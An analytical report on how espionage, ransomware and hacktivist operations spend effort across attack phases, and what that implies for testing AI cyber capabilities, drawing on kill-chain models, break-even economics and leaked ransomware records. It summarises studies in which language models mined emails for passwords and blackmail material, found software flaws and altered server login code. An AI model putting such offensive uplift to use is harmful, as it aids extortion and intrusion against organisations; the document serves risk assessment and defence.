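# What state espionage, ransomware and hacktivist operations spend on each phase of an attack, and what that means for testing AI

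## Attack phases, types of attacker and the meaning of cost

A cyberattack on an organisation is usually a series of steps that can take weeks or months in total. The attacker has to pick a target, find a way in, keep the access, work out what is worth taking or breaking, and then do something with it. Every step takes working time, and some also cost money. Intelligence services, ransomware crews (criminals who lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment) and hacktivists (people who attack computer systems for a political cause) all mount such attacks, but they probably divide their effort among the steps differently.

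AI models can now do part of this work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, groups linked to states have used AI to analyse published software flaws and write code for hacking tools, while underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled criminals. AI developers test their models for such abilities, often one skill at a time. A score on one skill does not show which attackers would benefit if an AI model made one phase of an attack cheap.

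In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI may sharply reduce the money, time or expertise needed for phases of an attack that used to demand a lot. One of their examples is the search for an unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months. The argument seems right, but it applies only to attackers who need those phases. A crew that gets in with bought passwords saves nothing when unknown flaws become easy to find.

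### Seven phases in one office

The usual way to divide an attack into phases is the kill chain. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted it from US military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains*. It is called a chain because a failure at any phase stops the whole attack.

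Take an invented engineering firm of 150 people that designs pumping stations for water companies. It has office PCs, a file server full of drawings, an accounts system, backups and a public website. An attack on it could run like this:

1. Reconnaissance. The attacker chooses the firm and learns from its website and from conference programmes who works there and on what.
2. Weaponization. The attacker joins a remote-access program to an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and hides both in a document that looks like an invitation to tender.
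3. Delivery. An email carries the document to an engineer in the bids team.
4. Exploitation. The engineer opens it and the attacker's code runs. There may be no software flaw involved, if the attacker can simply persuade the engineer to run the code.
5. Installation. The code leaves a backdoor on the engineer's PC, so that the attacker can come back.
6. Command and control. The PC contacts a server that the attacker runs, and a person elsewhere can now type commands on it.
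7. Actions on objectives. Only at this point does the attacker copy the drawings, encrypt the file server or move on to other machines.

Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders who faced espionage campaigns lasting years, and this limits how well their list of seven phases works for recording costs. The first six phases lead up to control of a single machine. The spread from the engineer's PC to the file server, the accounts system and the backups all falls into the seventh. A ransomware crew that needs to lock most of the firm at once could do most of its work in that last phase, and a table with one row per phase would then put most of the cost in a single row without breaking it down.

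The model fits hacktivists less well. Someone who floods the firm's public website with traffic until it stops responding (a distributed denial-of-service attack, or DDoS) never enters the office network. Phases four to six matter to that person only if they hijack other people's machines to produce the traffic. The model also has no clear place for the months spent looking for a new flaw, since weaponization, as Hutchins and colleagues define it, begins when the attacker already has an exploit.

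### What the MITRE tactics add

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a finer list in ATT&CK, its catalogue of observed attacker behaviour. The list consists of tactics, which are the goals behind an attacker's actions. It now has 15 tactics for office and cloud networks. Older studies count 14 because MITRE split "defense evasion" in April 2026 into stealth, which means looking like normal activity, and defense impairment, which means breaking the security tools (*Updates*, 2026). Under the tactics, the October 2026 version lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

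Three of the tactics separate kinds of work that the kill chain groups together. MITRE defines persistence as keeping access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. The backdoor on the engineer's PC disappears when the firm replaces the PC, so an intruder who wants to still have access in three years needs other ways back in and someone to maintain them.

Lateral movement means entering and controlling further systems on the network. The intruder can install tools for this or use real accounts and the network's own administration software, which MITRE notes may be stealthier. Security analysts call using a victim's own tools "living off the land". Collection means gathering the data that serves the attacker's goal. MITRE treats it separately from exfiltration, which means getting the data out. At the engineering firm, collection could mean finding forty useful drawings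 among several hundred thousand files.

Even this list has no separate category for triage, the sorting of stolen data to find the part worth reading, selling or using as a threat. It also has none for negotiating a ransom or running the channel on which a hacktivist group announces its attacks. These jobs take labour too, and a study that counts only what happens on the victim's machines will miss them.

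### Secrets, money, attention

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) sorts attackers by motive: states act mostly for geopolitical reasons, criminals for money and hacktivists for ideology. What each needs from an attack is also useful to a study of costs. Ransomware crews need payment, and hacktivists need attention. A state may need secrets, but it may also want pre-positioning, which is access it gains and holds now so that it can cause disruption in a later crisis.

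The engineering firm could interest a state for both reasons. One intruder copies the drawings to learn how the pumping stations work, while another wants the firm's connections to its clients in case it ever has reason to stop the pumps. The two may look identical from inside the network for a long time. The second intruder may never stop the pumps, in which case nearly everything it spends goes on getting in and staying in.

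CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) treats espionage and prepositioning as a single class. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, put 38% of the malicious activity it recorded in 2025 under "cyberespionage & prepositioning", 30% under cybercrime and 16% under opportunistic attacks. It infers the attackers' motives and warns that sorting activity this way is "not an exact science".

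The types of attacker also overlap. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that states sometimes seek money and that some work with organised criminals. CERT-EU writes of "supposed hacktivists" throughout, and found that such groups typically exaggerated their impact during the June 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran. It is therefore safer to classify attackers by their aims than by the names they choose for themselves.

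### What counts as a cost

An attack takes labour, money (for servers, software or stolen passwords) and time, and it carries a risk of exposure. Time is counted separately from labour because an intruder can wait four months for an administrator to log in while doing very little work. Exposure can end the attacker's access, identify the people responsible, or ruin a tool that the same group is using on other victims. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out that skilled attackers sometimes choose widely available tools partly because these make it harder to tell who is responsible. Hacktivists want the attack itself to be exposed and only their own identities hidden.

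No common unit covers all four. Leaked criminal records can show wages and purchases, government advisories can show how long an intruder stayed, and monitoring of hacktivists can show how many attacks they announced. Rodriguez and colleagues describe cost as time, effort, knowledge and scalability, but in their survey they asked experts for days of work and direct expenses, then converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000.

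The choice of salary can greatly change both the estimated cost of a phase and labour's share of it, even when the attack is the same. Suppose a phase takes 20 days of work and $10,000 of equipment. If the worker earns $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day, the phase costs $50,000 and labour makes up four fifths of it. If the worker earns $50,000 a year, the phase costs $14,000 and labour makes up less than a third.

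Some costs are fixed: the attacker pays once, however many victims follow. The marginal cost per victim is what it takes to attack one more. Hutchins and colleagues observe that intruders must re-use tools and infrastructure for an intrusion to be economical, which is another way of saying that they need to spread a fixed cost. (Whether the next victim is worth attacking depends on the marginal cost and the expected gain.)

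A cost profile is how an attacker's total effort and money are divided among the phases of an attack, and it changes with the number of victims. If a tool takes 100 days to build and one day to use on each victim, building it accounts for 99% of the total effort if there is one victim and 9% if there are a thousand.

An attacker's cost profile gives a first estimate of how much AI could save them. If a phase makes up a share *s* of the attacker's total cost, and AI reduces the cost of that phase to a fraction *r* of its original value, the total falls by a fraction *s*(1 − *r*). For example, if AI cuts the cost of writing malware by 90%, an attacker who spends 60% of their total on it saves 54% of the total, while one who spends 5% on it saves only 4.5%.

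This arithmetic applies only to attackers who could already complete the whole attack. For those who could not, the chance of success matters more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates this chance by multiplying the probabilities of completing each phase, given that the earlier ones succeeded, whereas costs are added. Help that makes a phase certain to succeed raises the overall chance by about a ninth if the phase already worked nine times in ten, but multiplies it by five if the phase worked one time in five.

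Good numbers for this method are hard to find. For one type of attack, the takeover of an organisation's network domain, the paper's phase-by-phase figures multiply to 8.4%, while its estimate from evidence on the whole chain is 60%. Because the two results differ about sevenfold, it seems unwise to rely on the exact value of either.

### Why an AI assessment has to choose

An AI cyber assessment tests whether a model has abilities that could make serious cyberattacks easier. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the main methods. They include capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system to find a hidden string; cyber ranges, which imitate whole networks; and controlled trials, which compare people using AI with people using, for example, a search engine.

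Such trials measure uplift, which is how much AI improves an attacker's results. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) counts a higher chance of success, a larger volume of attacks, or the ability to hit better-defended targets as uplift. A crew that already knows how to break into firms may gain only the larger volume, but the extra attacks could still do a great deal of harm.

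Most tests examine a sub-capability, an ability needed for part of an attack that testers can assess separately, such as developing exploits or sorting stolen data. There are many sub-capabilities, and the tests vary widely in cost and in how much they prove. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers choose among them based on their resources, the abilities they expect the model to have and how mature the tests are.

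*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for testing the whole kill chain, so that results do not reflect only one class of threat, such as attacks on websites. This is good advice for a complete programme, but a developer with limited staff still has to decide which tests to run first and which ones justify an expensive, realistic setting.

The setting of a test can determine its result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tests in which a model reads source code do not reliably predict how it will perform where attackers cannot see the code. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that cyber ranges may have no defenders. In such a range, an easily detected intrusion scores as well as a stealthy one unless the scoring penalises detection, so the test reveals little about how much a model helps attackers avoid detection.

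A threat model states who is assumed to attack whom, by what route and for what purpose, which gives a reason for choosing one test over another. Existing threat models cover some attackers more than others. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' risk thresholds mostly concern help for low-skilled attackers and fully automated attacks. It also found that nearly every company treats the discovery of unknown flaws as a major marker, and that the companies' frameworks generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups.

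*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes six attributes for describing attackers in AI risk tests: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Like most rankings by capability, these describe what an attacker has and leave out the attacker's purpose. A ransomware crew and an intelligence contractor could be similar on several of them and still spend their time on different phases because their purposes differ.

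### The common summary, as a hypothesis

Security companies often summarise the differences between types of attacker in a table. In Trend Micro's, state-type groups use advanced custom tools and maintain a long-term presence, criminals use off-the-shelf malware against a broad range of targets, and hacktivists use publicly available tools in short attacks tied to events. States are usually thought to spend on tools, stealth and persistence, ransomware crews on access, lateral movement and extortion, and hacktivists on choosing targets and getting publicity.

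This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis, and each part of it could turn out wrong.

| Attacker | Where the summary puts the cost | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Tools, stealth, persistence | Operations that run mainly on cheap, common tools, or spend most of their labour on sorting what they stole |
| Ransomware crew | Access, lateral movement, extortion | Accounts in which software development or office overheads dominate |
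| Hacktivist | Targets, publicity | Groups that spend more on attack traffic or on real intrusions than on being noticed |

Circular reasoning is also a risk. CERT-EU infers the motive behind an attack partly from how sophisticated and persistent the attacker's behaviour was, which is reasonable for an agency that has to classify thousands of events. But if analysts classify intrusions as espionage because they are patient and skilled, their statistics will show that spies are patient and skilled whether or not that is true. Better evidence on what each type of attacker spends has to come from cases where the attacker was identified by other means, such as the attacker's own records, a contract or a court case.

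## Economic theory: what one more victim costs

Most internet users neglect even basic security, yet only a small fraction come to harm in any year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this by what each extra victim costs the attacker. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on how many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes some work on every victim, so twice as many victims cost twice as much.

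His example of a scalable attack is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the spammer just broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. A targeted attacker with the same budget who spends an hour of minimum-wage labour on each victim can reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many, so the targeted attacker has to succeed far more often or take far more from each victim.

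A higher success rate alone is unlikely to make up for the extra cost of targeting. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for emails tailored to them, only a 4.5-fold improvement. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth much more than average. Value must be concentrated in a few people, and the attacker must be able to identify them from outside before doing the work. Wealth is certainly concentrated, since only 1.8% of people in the United States have more than the average. The targeted attacker ignores everyone else, even those with weak passwords.

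Companies probably meet both conditions better than private individuals do, since their revenue is often public. But Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, shows that picking victims is still hard. Suppose one potential victim in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest.

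### Why many possible attacks never pay

Scalable attacks can also be unprofitable. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, point out that an attacker who targets a whole population gets the average return, including all the failures. One of their examples is guessing that people use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of people do, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker gets into one account for every million people attacked. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account, and each receives on average a hundredth of the money.

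Other reasons Florêncio and Herley give are that the bank may catch the fraud, or that there may be an easier way to rob equally rich victims. Their model covers only attackers who want money and do not know their victims. It leaves out "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient, well-resourced groups that are often part of a state.

Getting into an account may also be easier than getting the money out. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that the bank cannot recall. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords. An AI model that stole passwords for free would be little help to a thief who had run out of mules.

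Some evidence suggests that fixed costs hold attackers back in practice. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams reasoned that if exploits are expensive to develop, mass attackers will put off developing new ones. They predicted that these attackers would mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and take up new flaws slowly. Data on two million attack signatures matched these predictions.

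### A break-even formula

One formula covers most of this:

net gain = *N*(*pV* − *m*) − *F*

An attacker pays a fixed cost *F*, plus a marginal cost *m* for each of *N* targets, whether or not the attack on that target succeeds. A share *p* of the attacks succeed, and each success is worth *V* to the attacker. The average cost per target is *m* + *F*/*N*, and the attacker breaks even when *V* equals this average divided by *p*.

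The table applies the formula to three invented operations. The last two columns show the average cost per target if AI cuts either the marginal cost or the fixed cost by 90%.

| Operation | *F* | *m* | *N* | Cost per target | *m* cut by 90% | *F* cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass exploitation | $1,000,000 | $200 | 2,000 | $700 | $520 | $250 |
| Hands-on ransomware | $50,000 | $20,000 | 20 | $22,500 | $4,500 | $20,250 |
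| Espionage | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | 5 | $500,000 | $230,000 | $320,000 |

When the marginal cost falls, the cost per target drops by 80% for hands-on ransomware, 54% for espionage and 26% for mass exploitation. Espionage saves the most in dollars, at $270,000 per target. When the fixed cost falls instead, mass exploitation gains most and ransomware saves only 10%.

The cut in marginal cost also changes which victims are worth attacking. If one ransomware attack in five succeeds, the break-even value of a victim falls from $112,500 to $22,500. Suppose the engineering firm with 150 staff could pay at most $60,000. The crew would have lost money attacking firms like it before the cut, but would now make a profit.

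The ranking depends on the figures. A crew that spent $1 million on its own software and attacked only 20 firms would save 26%, the same as the mass exploiter. The ranking also assumes that each attacker keeps to the same number of targets. If their budgets stay the same instead, all three can attack ten times as many targets, because the fixed cost is unchanged and each further target costs a tenth as much. They are then limited by the number of targets worth attacking. The mass exploiter can run out of organisations that use the flawed software, and the spy can run out of interesting secrets. The ransomware crew is less likely to run out, because a lower break-even value makes smaller firms worth attacking.

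### Does this separate crime from espionage?

The distinction between scalable and targeted attacks works better for sorting operations than for sorting attackers, because criminals and intelligence services can both carry out either kind. Ransomware against large firms is targeted. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes an automated prototype that costs about $0.70 a run, notes that gangs have favoured high-profile victims over volume. Other criminals, such as the Cl0p group, have used a single flaw against many organisations at once. An intelligence service can do the same and decide afterwards whose files to read.

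A spy's *V* is also not money, so there is no break-even price to calculate. The cost side of the formula still applies, because an agency with a fixed budget can afford more targets when each one costs less. Herley's condition that value must be visible may matter less to the agency, which can accept many fruitless intrusions if one produces an important secret.

For hacktivists, *V* is attention, which probably does not grow in proportion to *N*. The fiftieth website a group takes down in a week may get no coverage. A lower marginal cost would then lead to more attacks without bringing the group much more attention.

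### Can attacks be both broad and tailored?

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from the same trade-off. An attacker can put a lot of effort into one valuable victim or very little into each of millions, but almost never both. They argue that language models will remove this limit for criminals who want money. Models could lower *F* by reducing the cost of finding flaws in software with few users. Models could also raise *V* by working out the most profitable way to exploit each victim, without the human labour that would normally raise *m*.

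Most of the experiments concern what an attacker does after getting in. In one, software searched for passwords in half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, and the models cost $60 to $100.

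The researchers then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that employee wrote to. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague. A blackmailer could use this kind of information, and a keyword search would not reliably find it. Processing all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars.

Models also worked better than conventional tools with other languages and formats. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords, less than a tenth of its English result, while the model's count changed by no more than 6%. In scanned government files on the Kennedy assassination, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers, while the conventional method found 142. Another model searched 680 Enron phone calls and meetings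 for about $15 and found three clearly incriminating conversations. But a search of a million images from the web found only 12 with real financial information, and at roughly a cent per image it would have cost about $10,000.

The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, to test how well it could find flaws. It flagged 54 as vulnerable. They checked these by hand and confirmed 19, including three serious flaws. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, excluding the labour of checking. They concluded that such a search would probably not be profitable at 2025 prices, because so few people use each extension.

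In other tests, models acted on a system that the attacker already controlled. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out a $500 transfer in a bank's web application with 11 clicks and seven text entries, for about $3. The real bank asks for a second confirmation, so this would not have worked as a theft. The same model changed the login code on five kinds of web server so that it captured passwords, and restarted four of them.

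These experiments are good evidence that models can do the tailoring, but weaker evidence that it is profitable, because no victim was asked for money and the Enron emails date from a time when people emailed passwords more freely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports a strong consensus among its experts that a victim's finances, backups and insurance limit ransoms more than the attacker's skill does. If they are right, tailoring may not raise *V* much for companies, and most of the criminal's gain would have to come from a lower *m*.

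### What has become cheaper since

Carlini and colleagues expected prices to fall, and they have. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated a factor of 13. If security work gets cheaper as fast as benchmark questions do, the $270 search of browser extensions would cost between $6 and $24 after eighteen months.

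Researching a victim has become cheap too. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 profiles from the forum Hacker News that linked to their owners' real identities, and removed the identifying details. AI agents with web search correctly named 67% of the owners, and about 90% of the names they gave were right. Each profile cost $1 to $4, and the same work could take a human investigator hours. The researchers warn that these people were easier to identify than most pseudonymous users.

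Herley calculated that tailoring the emails in the $2,800 spam campaign would pay only if it added no more than a few thousandths of a cent to the cost of each. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) generated phishing emails based on a person's social media for $0.002 to $0.004 each, at the prices of older models. That is about a hundred times too expensive for the spam campaign. But if tailoring again made emails 4.5 times as successful, it would pay for any fraud that earns more than about a tenth of a cent per generic email.

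Fixed costs may be falling as well. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues judged that models were not yet good at finding unknown flaws in popular software, and that they would do little for states, which already had the resources they needed. The judgement about finding flaws is now out of date. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview identified thousands of candidate flaws in major operating systems and browsers and developed some exploits autonomously. According to the paper, however, the price of a dependable chain of exploits does not fall to the cost of running the model. Brokers have paid millions of dollars for such chains, and finding a candidate flaw is only the first step in building one.

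### Lohn's answer: more layers

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that cheap attempts can be profitable even if few of them succeed. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how defenders can respond. Today a worm or botnet repeats the same attack, so a target that resists it once will usually resist it every time. Lohn asks what happens if AI makes every attempt different.

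Suppose that a target has *k* layers of defence, that each fails against an attempt with probability *q*, and that an attacker must get past all of them. (These letters replace Lohn's, which would clash with those above.) One attempt succeeds with probability *q*ᵏ. The chance that at least one of *A* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*ᵏ)ᴬ

With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, about one attempt in 4,600 gets through, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. Each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts needed by about 2.3. Lohn's main result is that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of layers.

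How reassuring this is depends on how strong the layers are. If each layer fails 43% of the time, three more layers offset a tenfold increase in attempts, but a millionfold increase takes 17 more. If each layer failed only 10% of the time, six more would offset the millionfold increase.

The result also assumes that the layers fail independently, but one stolen administrator password may open several at once. Lohn's earlier paper, *Defense in Depth* (2019), accounts for this with a factor that raises the chance of failure for each added layer. If that factor is 1.5, offsetting a millionfold increase takes 32 extra layers instead of 17. The same paper finds that similarity among attackers helps the defender, and thousands of agents running on the same AI model might well resemble each other.

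Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer stays broken once they have beaten it. The defender then has to detect them before they finish. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that each take an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that even one attacker gets through all 15 layers is below 5%. Lohn assumes here that the defender repairs every broken layer after a detection and that attackers do not share what they learn. The result also depends heavily on stealth. If the chance of noticing an attempt falls to 2.5%, a breach is almost certain under the same formula.

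Lohn's formula also assumes that the attacker's use of AI does not itself weaken the layers. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, attackers pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, and the AI makes the defender's investments less effective. The more the defender has invested, the more an attacker gains from extra AI, because there is more defence to weaken. Extra layers can still help in this model, but less than Lohn's formula implies.

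Lohn's *A* counts attempts on a single target, whereas Carlini and colleagues consider attackers who spread their attempts over many. The break-even formula can connect the two, since extra layers of defence reduce *p*. In the ransomware example, AI cut the break-even value of a victim from $112,500 to $22,500. Two more independent layers, each failing 43% of the time, would reduce the success rate from 20% to about 3.7% and raise the break-even value to about $122,000. A firm that added them would be no more attractive to the crew than it was before AI. The crew could still turn to firms that had not added them. Small firms may struggle to add any because, as Lohn acknowledges, each defence can cost money and slow people's work.

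## Leaked records of ransomware groups

Many ransomware groups operate as ransomware-as-a-service. A core group supplies the encryption software, a website for negotiating with victims and a leak site for publishing stolen files. Affiliates, who are criminals outside the core group, attack organisations with these tools and share each ransom with the group. Other specialists sell the affiliates access to networks or turn their bitcoin into cash. Because these people pay one another, some phases of an attack have a price, and leaks have made several of these prices public.

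### Four leaks

Internal records from at least four large ransomware groups have leaked since 2022. Vectra AI's *From Conti to The Gentlemen* lists more than 200,000 chat messages from Conti (February 2022), more than 196,000 from Black Basta (February 2025), the database of LockBit's affiliate panel (May 2025), and 3,366 messages with some files from The Gentlemen (May 2026). Chats are good evidence of who does which job and how members choose victims. A database is better for counting and for estimating averages, because people in chats mostly discuss the cases that interest them.

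The LockBit panel was the website where affiliates generated a copy of the ransomware for each victim (a "build") and negotiated with them. Its records run from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. Gray, Manatova and colleagues counted 75 users, 1,183 builds and 18 ransom payments in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*. The data look genuine, because they compared the payments with bitcoin's public ledger and found that a commission of about 20% reached LockBit within 24 hours of each ransom.

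These records, however, describe LockBit at a low point, after police from several countries seized its servers in February 2024 in Operation Cronos. The panel was also a "lite" version, open to anyone who paid a small fee. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, found that the group had labelled 62 of the 75 users "newbie" and only five "verified". LockBit's leader said that better affiliates used a separate, full panel. Trellix, in *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak*, doubts that the two panels differed much, because some verified affiliates used the lite one for high-value victims.

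The leaked records contain little about what affiliates spend. The panel recorded an attack only from the build onwards, so it has no prices for access, tools or helpers and no hours of work. Gray and colleagues found that one column, which seems intended to show which password-stealing program had provided the access, was empty. The Gentlemen's chats contain a few details. According to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), one member had set up a powerful computer just for guessing passwords, but there is no price for it.

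### From break-in to cash

An access broker is a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access. If a broker has a working login for the engineering firm with 150 staff, the broker has already done the reconnaissance, delivery and exploitation for the buyer. Published average prices for such access differ widely. The Record, a news site, cites figures from the firm Darkweb IQ showing that the average fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports a mean asking price of $113,275 for the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier.

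Most of the price increase Rapid7 reported probably comes from a change in its sample. The company added two forums, and sellers on one of them, DarkForums, asked far more than sellers anywhere else. On the other, RAMP, the mean price was almost $6,400. Among the forums already in the sample, prices rose sixfold on one and halved on another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* gives a more useful figure from Rapid7's data for late 2024: 39% of offers were priced between $500 and $1,000. A few hundred to a few thousand dollars therefore seems reasonable for access to the engineering firm, though brokers charge more for victims with large revenues.

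Where brokers stated the level of access they were selling, Rapid7 found that 32% offered domain administrator rights, which give control of the accounts on a whole Windows network. An affiliate who buys these rights skips much of the work of gaining control inside the network. The affiliate also takes on the risk that the firm never pays a ransom, because the broker keeps the money either way.

The affiliate then does the work inside the network. The Gentlemen's members map the network and look for administrator rights. Check Point Research found that they also put significant effort into disabling security software. They then spread to more machines, copy data and encrypt files. The group's administrator often assigns a victim to a team of two or three. An affiliate keeps 80% of the ransom at LockBit and 90% at The Gentlemen, where several people often split that share. Affiliates receive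 no wage, so they earn nothing for weeks of work if the victim refuses to pay.

The core group's costs are mostly fixed because it writes the ransomware and runs the panel and leak site for all its affiliates. LockBit advertised a joining fee of $777, and Vojtáš (2025), in *Ransomware Inc. The Business Model Behind LockBit's Millions*, found amounts from about $700 to $810 in the database. LockBit's leader boasted that these fees brought in $100,000 a month, but Trellix estimates that they brought in $10,000 to $11,000 over the panel's whole life. Commissions on ransoms brought in about $466,000, so the group depended on ransoms almost as much as its affiliates did, but it could spread the risk over all their victims.

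LockBit let affiliates collect the ransom themselves and then pay the group its 20%. The group protected its share by withholding the decryption tool until it received the commission. Its leader also took a large personal risk. Police named him in May 2024, and there is a $10 million reward for his capture.

LockBit's affiliates did most of the negotiating. The opening message was automatic and typically appeared five seconds after the panel registered a victim. Castaño and colleagues sorted the attackers' messages in 51 chats by meaning and found the same stages recurring, which suggests that affiliates worked from a script. But their discounts ranged from 10% to 80%, so the script did not set the price.

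KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) reports that affiliates control the negotiations at The Gentlemen too, but Check Point Research found that the administrator was involved in large ones. He also drafted a follow-up letter, adaptable to any company, about the fines, reputational damage and disruption that would follow if it refused to pay. In one case the group asked for $250,000 and got $190,000. Neither group's records show a separate fee for negotiating.

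Finally, ransomware groups have to turn their bitcoin into spendable money. Castaño and colleagues traced LockBit payments and found that most of the money went to two addresses that appear to belong to exchanges. The Gentlemen's administrator mentioned about 800 transactions through bitcoin buyers, one of whom would not handle less than 400,000 roubles at a time. Members worried that buyers could trace the coins to a crime. The published analyses give no commission rate for laundering, so laundering's share of the total cost is unknown.

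### How many victims pay

Gray and colleagues report that LockBit's payment rate fell from 54.1% before Operation Cronos to 11.5% after it, but the two figures measure different things. The earlier one comes from the British National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, which says that 148 of LockBit's 194 affiliates built attacks and 119 negotiated with victims. Of those 119, 39 seem never to have received a ransom. The other 80 did, and they make up 54.1% of the 148 who built attacks.

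The agency's figures of 148 and 80 count people, but Gray and colleagues treat the 148 as attacks and the 80 as paying victims. Computer Weekly reports that the agency put the number of LockBit attacks at over 7,000. The 11.5% figure, in contrast, comes from 18 payments among 156 compromised victims.

A fair comparison has to count affiliates in both periods. Before the takedown, 54% of affiliates who built attacks were paid at least once, compared with 10 out of 54 (19%) on the leaked panel. This is still a large fall, though about threefold instead of nearly fivefold. It may also overstate the change, because the earlier figures run from 2022 to 2024 and the panel covers only four months, which gave affiliates less time to be paid.

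The 11.5% also depends on who counts as a victim. In the same database, the figure is 8% across all victim records, 15% among the 118 victims whom Gray and colleagues confirmed, and 22% among the 81 who discussed a ransom.

Payment rates have fallen elsewhere too. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that the rate was 78.9% in 2022, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025 (Computing, *Ransomware payments at record low*). In *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, Hinton (2026) reports that the share of clients of GuidePoint, a security firm, who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The lower figure represents only about six payments in 29 cases.

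Coveware, which handles ransomware cases for victims, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the share of its clients that paid fell to a record low in the second quarter. Where criminals had only stolen data, 15% paid. Coveware thinks companies have learned that paying does not guarantee silence. In 2024, police found that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete.

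Surveys produce higher figures. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of the organisations whose data criminals had encrypted said they paid. Each method misses different victims. An organisation that restored everything from backups within a day may never hire a negotiating firm, and one that paid quickly may never appear on a leak site.

Attacks have meanwhile increased. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 2,830 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter. The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in three months. LockBit has dropped out of the top ten.

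Ransomware groups still collect large sums even though a smaller share of victims pay, because those who pay are paying more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransoms in 2025, and that the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. Chainalysis also traced about $14 million to access brokers, equal to less than 2% of the ransoms. The true share is probably higher, since the company expects to identify more brokers' accounts.

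### What an affiliate can afford to spend

If a ransom is $200,000 and the affiliate keeps 80%, each paying victim is worth $160,000 to the affiliate. The affiliate breaks even when its average cost per victim equals $160,000 times the share of victims who pay.

| Victims counted | Share who paid | Break-even cost per victim |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit panel, all 246 victim records | 7.7% | $12,400 |
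| LockBit panel, 156 compromised victims | 11.5% | $18,400 |
| LockBit panel, 118 confirmed victims | 15.3% | $24,400 |
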